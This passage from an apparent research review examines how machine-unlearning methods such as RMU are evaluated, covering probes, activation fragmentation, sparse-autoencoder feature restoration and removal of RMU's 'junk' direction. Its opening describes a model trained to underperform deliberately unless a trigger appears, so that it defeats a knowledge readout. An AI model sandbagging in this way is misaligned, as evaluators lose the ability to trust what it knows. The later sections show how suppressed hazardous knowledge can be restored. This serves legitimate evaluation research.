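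A developer can also train a model to defeat the readout. Dingeto built a model that deliberately underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger. The model scored 71% with the trigger, but when the trigger was absent, the readout found no more than it would for questions whose answers the model didn't know.

Goel and colleagues also rank RMU as the most thorough method, using their measure of how much a model's activations reveal about whether a text was in the forget set. They train one probe on the original model's final-layer activations and another on the unlearned model's, and require the two to agree. The information that both can extract is the residual knowledge, which can be at most 1 bit. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU:

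| Method | Residual knowledge (bits) | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Retrained control | 0.002 | Not reported | |

The retrained control scores near zero, which is reassuring, and the methods rank in the same order for Gemma and Qwen models. But residual and unlearned knowledge should add up to the same total in every row, because that total is by definition the information in the original model's activations, and all five methods started from the same model. The total instead ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, so the estimates may be off by an amount close to the gap between gradient ascent and RMU.

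RMU's low score is also surprising because the method trains a model to treat forget-set text differently, which should make that text easier to identify. Łucki and colleagues found that hazardous and harmless text were almost completely separable in an RMU model's activations. The score may be low because Goel and colleagues looked only at the final layer, where the difference could have faded. Residual knowledge still partly predicted the success of two kinds of attack, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.71.

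Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for knowledge in the way activations change when a question names a particular subject. They take a question $q_i$ about Harry Potter and $K$ versions of it with the names replaced, $a_i^{(k)}$, and calculate the difference in activations $h$:

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h\left(a_i^{(k)}\right).$$

These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. Peleg and colleagues call this scatter fragmentation. One of their measures averages the differences within batches of questions, scales each average to length 1, and takes the mean squared distance between pairs of these scaled averages. This equals $2 - 2\bar{c}$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine between the pairs. An average cosine of 0.9 gives a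 fragmentation of 0.2, and one of 0.3 gives 1.4.

In all ten models tested, fragmentation was higher for TOFU's invented authors than for Harry Potter, by 1.2 on average. Knowledge may not be the only reason, because the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world, while the TOFU questions may concern several unrelated people, whose names would shift the activations in different directions regardless of what the model knows. Questions about a single invented world would be a fairer comparison.

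Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models. Gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones to zero but barely changed fragmentation, which suggests that some of the original structure survived. The study had no retrained control to show how much fragmentation to expect from a model that had really lost the subject.

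Fragmentation also predicted recovery inconsistently. Models with more fragmentation recovered less when the prompt included worked examples (a correlation of −0.51), though the examples hardly helped any of the models, so this correlation concerns small differences. But on two related measures of scatter, models with more scattered activations recovered more under optimised prompts (+0.45) and under direct changes to the activations (+0.48). An evaluator therefore couldn't tell from a high fragmentation score whether a model was more or less likely to recover.

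### Restoring features with a sparse autoencoder

Experimenters can also put missing information back into the activations and see whether the rest of the network responds to it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Suppression or Deletion* with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary, and then rebuilds the activations from that description. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as feathers.

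The experiment used an image classifier trained first on ImageNet-21K, a large general image collection, and then on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Twelve methods then made it forget the class "bird". Switching off the 20 features that best identified birds lowered accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than 0.3 points.

They then ran each bird picture through both the original and the unlearned network. If a bird feature had the value $h_o$ in the original and $h_u$ in the unlearned network, they replaced the latter with

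$$\hat{h} = h_u + \alpha\,(h_o - h_u), \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

The later layers of the unlearned network processed the result. If the network labelled the picture "bird" again, Jang, Lee and colleagues counted the knowledge as suppressed. If it didn't, they counted it as deleted. The last column gives the best result from three layers:

| Method | What it does | Accuracy on birds after unlearning | Highest after restoration |
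|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Trains the pretrained network on the other nine classes | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| AdvNegGrad | Combines gradient ascent on birds with ordinary training on the rest | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| RandomLabel | Gives bird pictures random labels | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SCRUB | Trains the network to disagree with the original on birds | 6.0% | 100.0% |
| L1-Sparse | Pushes many weights toward zero | 0.0% | 99.4% |
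| SalUn | Changes only the weights that matter most for birds | 0.0% | 96.3% |
| Finetune | Continues training on the other classes | 46.9% | 94.0% |
| UNSIR | Damages the network with noise, then repairs it | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| SSD | Weakens weights that matter for birds | 1.3% | 48.3% |
| CF-K | Fine-tunes only the last few layers | 12.2% | 27.2% |
| Bad-T | Imitates an untrained network on birds | 9.5% | 0.6% |
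| EU-K | Resets the last few layers and retrains them | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Six methods went from 6% or less to over 90%. Jang, Lee and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress what they are supposed to delete, but that resetting layers does delete it.

Retrain never saw CIFAR-10's birds but still reached between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. The researchers suggest that it inherited bird features from ImageNet-21K. This is plausible, and it means that Retrain is not a control for a network that has never seen a bird.

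But inherited features can't fully explain why the network produced the right label. CIFAR-10's ten outputs were new, and the network's training included no picture labelled "bird". It may have had features for wings and beaks, but no labelled example had linked them to the "bird" output.

The restoration may have supplied the answer instead. The inserted values come from running a network that recognises birds on the same picture, so they already reflect its classification. The multiplier of 10 also makes them extreme. A feature with a value of 3 in the original network and 1 in the unlearned network becomes $1 + 10 \times 2 = 21$, seven times the original value. Such a large value might lower the scores of the nine familiar classes and leave "bird" with the highest score by default. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* similarly reports that some tests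 of language models add substantial new information to the model.

The test can also err in the opposite direction. Restoring the features at the first of the three layers reduced accuracy from 9.5% to 0.5% with Bad-T and from 12.2% to 0.1% with CF-K. If these networks had only lost some information about birds, putting it back shouldn't have made them worse. The extreme values may have disrupted them. EU-K's 0% is ambiguous for another reason. If the reset layers come after the insertion point, they may no longer respond to bird features, even if the earlier layers still produce them.

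A simple control would insert features from a picture of a bird while the network processes a picture of a truck. If the network then output "bird", the answer would have come from the inserted features. Other useful controls would be a multiplier of 1, random features of the same size, and a network pretrained without bird pictures.

Sharma and Trivedi (2026) ran a control of this kind on a language model in *Representational Inertia*. Their technique, activation stitching, replaces all of a model's activations at one layer with those of an earlier version of the model, then runs the remaining layers. When they shuffled the answer options so that the two versions saw them in different orders, the stitched RMU model gave the original model's answer 60.6% of the time and the answer that matched its own order 12.6% of the time, so the original model had supplied the answer. The RMU model did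 retain some knowledge, since it scored 48.9% after Sharma and Trivedi removed a direction they had found without using the original model.

### Inside an RMU model

Removing a direction is a fairer test than inserting features because it doesn't add anything to the activations. Arditi and Chughtai (2024) used this method in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* to study how RMU works in Zephyr-7B. On hazardous prompts, the RMU model's activations became much larger at the start of layer 8 and differed dramatically from the original model's from that point on. Arditi and Chughtai suggested that the RMU model adds a large random vector, which they call "junk", when it detects a hazardous topic, and otherwise adds nothing.

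A vector like this can disable later layers without changing their weights, because language models rescale their activations before each layer. If the vector is ten times as long as the rest of the activation and at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks the rest to about a tenth of its usual size. The later layers then receive only a weak signal from the question and respond mostly to the vector.

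Arditi and Chughtai estimated the junk vector from the average difference between the two models on hazardous prompts, then prevented the RMU model from using that direction. The model wrote coherently again and regained about 71% of its lost accuracy on biology and 45% on cybersecurity. Some of its fluent answers were still wrong, so they proposed that RMU may also make neurons that once helped with hazardous questions produce junk instead, which would destroy their original contribution. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

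Most of that deeper effect may have been leftover junk. Łucki and colleagues removed a different direction at each layer, which fully restored the biology score and raised the cybersecurity score from 28.9% to 41.9%, compared with 41.8% originally. This repair can't have supplied the answers, because it removes the same directions for every question, and those directions couldn't hold the answers to 1,273 biology questions.

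RMU also leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. Che and colleagues restricted its updates to three of Llama's 32 layers, so any knowledge stored in the other 29 must have survived.

Łucki and colleagues also traced how the junk appears within a prompt. In a question about microbes, the activations at layer 7 looked ordinary until the first part of the word "virulence". After that, nearly all of them pointed in similar directions, with cosines above 0.8. The original model showed no such change. The switch resembles the hard gate in the toy memory, except that it stays on for the rest of the text. Nearly identical activations contain little information about which answer is right, which helps explain why probes fail.

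The switch responds to vocabulary rather than intent. When Łucki and colleagues asked the model how to protect oneself from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer" and soon wrote nonsense. They suspect a feedback loop in which each mildly dangerous word the model writes adds more junk.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also supports this account. It replaced RMU's random vector with one associated with truthfulness. The models still unlearned the hazardous material and also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. RMU therefore seems to install whatever vector the developer chooses. TruthfulQA isn't about hazardous topics, so some of the effect must also reach ordinary text, and the switch is probably not perfectly selective.

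*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes a similar mechanism, built by hand, that adds a large vector whenever chosen features detect the unwanted topic. The mechanism also lowered scores on WMDP's biology questions, and in one model random vectors worked as well as the intended ones. Evidently, detecting a topic and then disrupting the activations is enough to imitate forgetting.

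Other unlearning methods may work differently. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports a search of models made with six methods for a single direction that controlled refusal. The search found a clean one only in a variant of RMU, where removing it cut refusals from 98% to zero.

### What RMU's damage curve could have revealed

Nobody could have worked out this mechanism from RMU's distance curve alone, because a deep loss at the target that partly extends to nearby topics would fit projection, a soft gate or an average over many hard gates. Arditi and Chughtai had much better clues. They could see that the loss function explicitly trains activations toward an arbitrary vector, and they could examine the activations directly.

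Other measurements of the model's output would have revealed more than multiple-choice accuracy, which stops falling at about 25%. Łucki and colleagues had the original model continue hazardous biology questions, then measured how well the RMU model predicted the text. Its perplexity was about 1,600 times the original's, or more than 10 extra bits of surprise per token. Ignorance of virology alone can't explain a gap that large, because the model would still predict ordinary grammar and common words.

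Plotting perplexity against position in the text would reveal more. If RMU works as a switch, perplexity should be normal up to the first trigger word and then jump, even on the easy words that follow. Comparing questions on the same topic with and without trigger words would test whether the damage depends on vocabulary. Such results would be good evidence that certain words trigger the disruption, but they wouldn't show whether the model still held the facts. Testing that required removing the disruption from the model's internal representations and asking the questions again.
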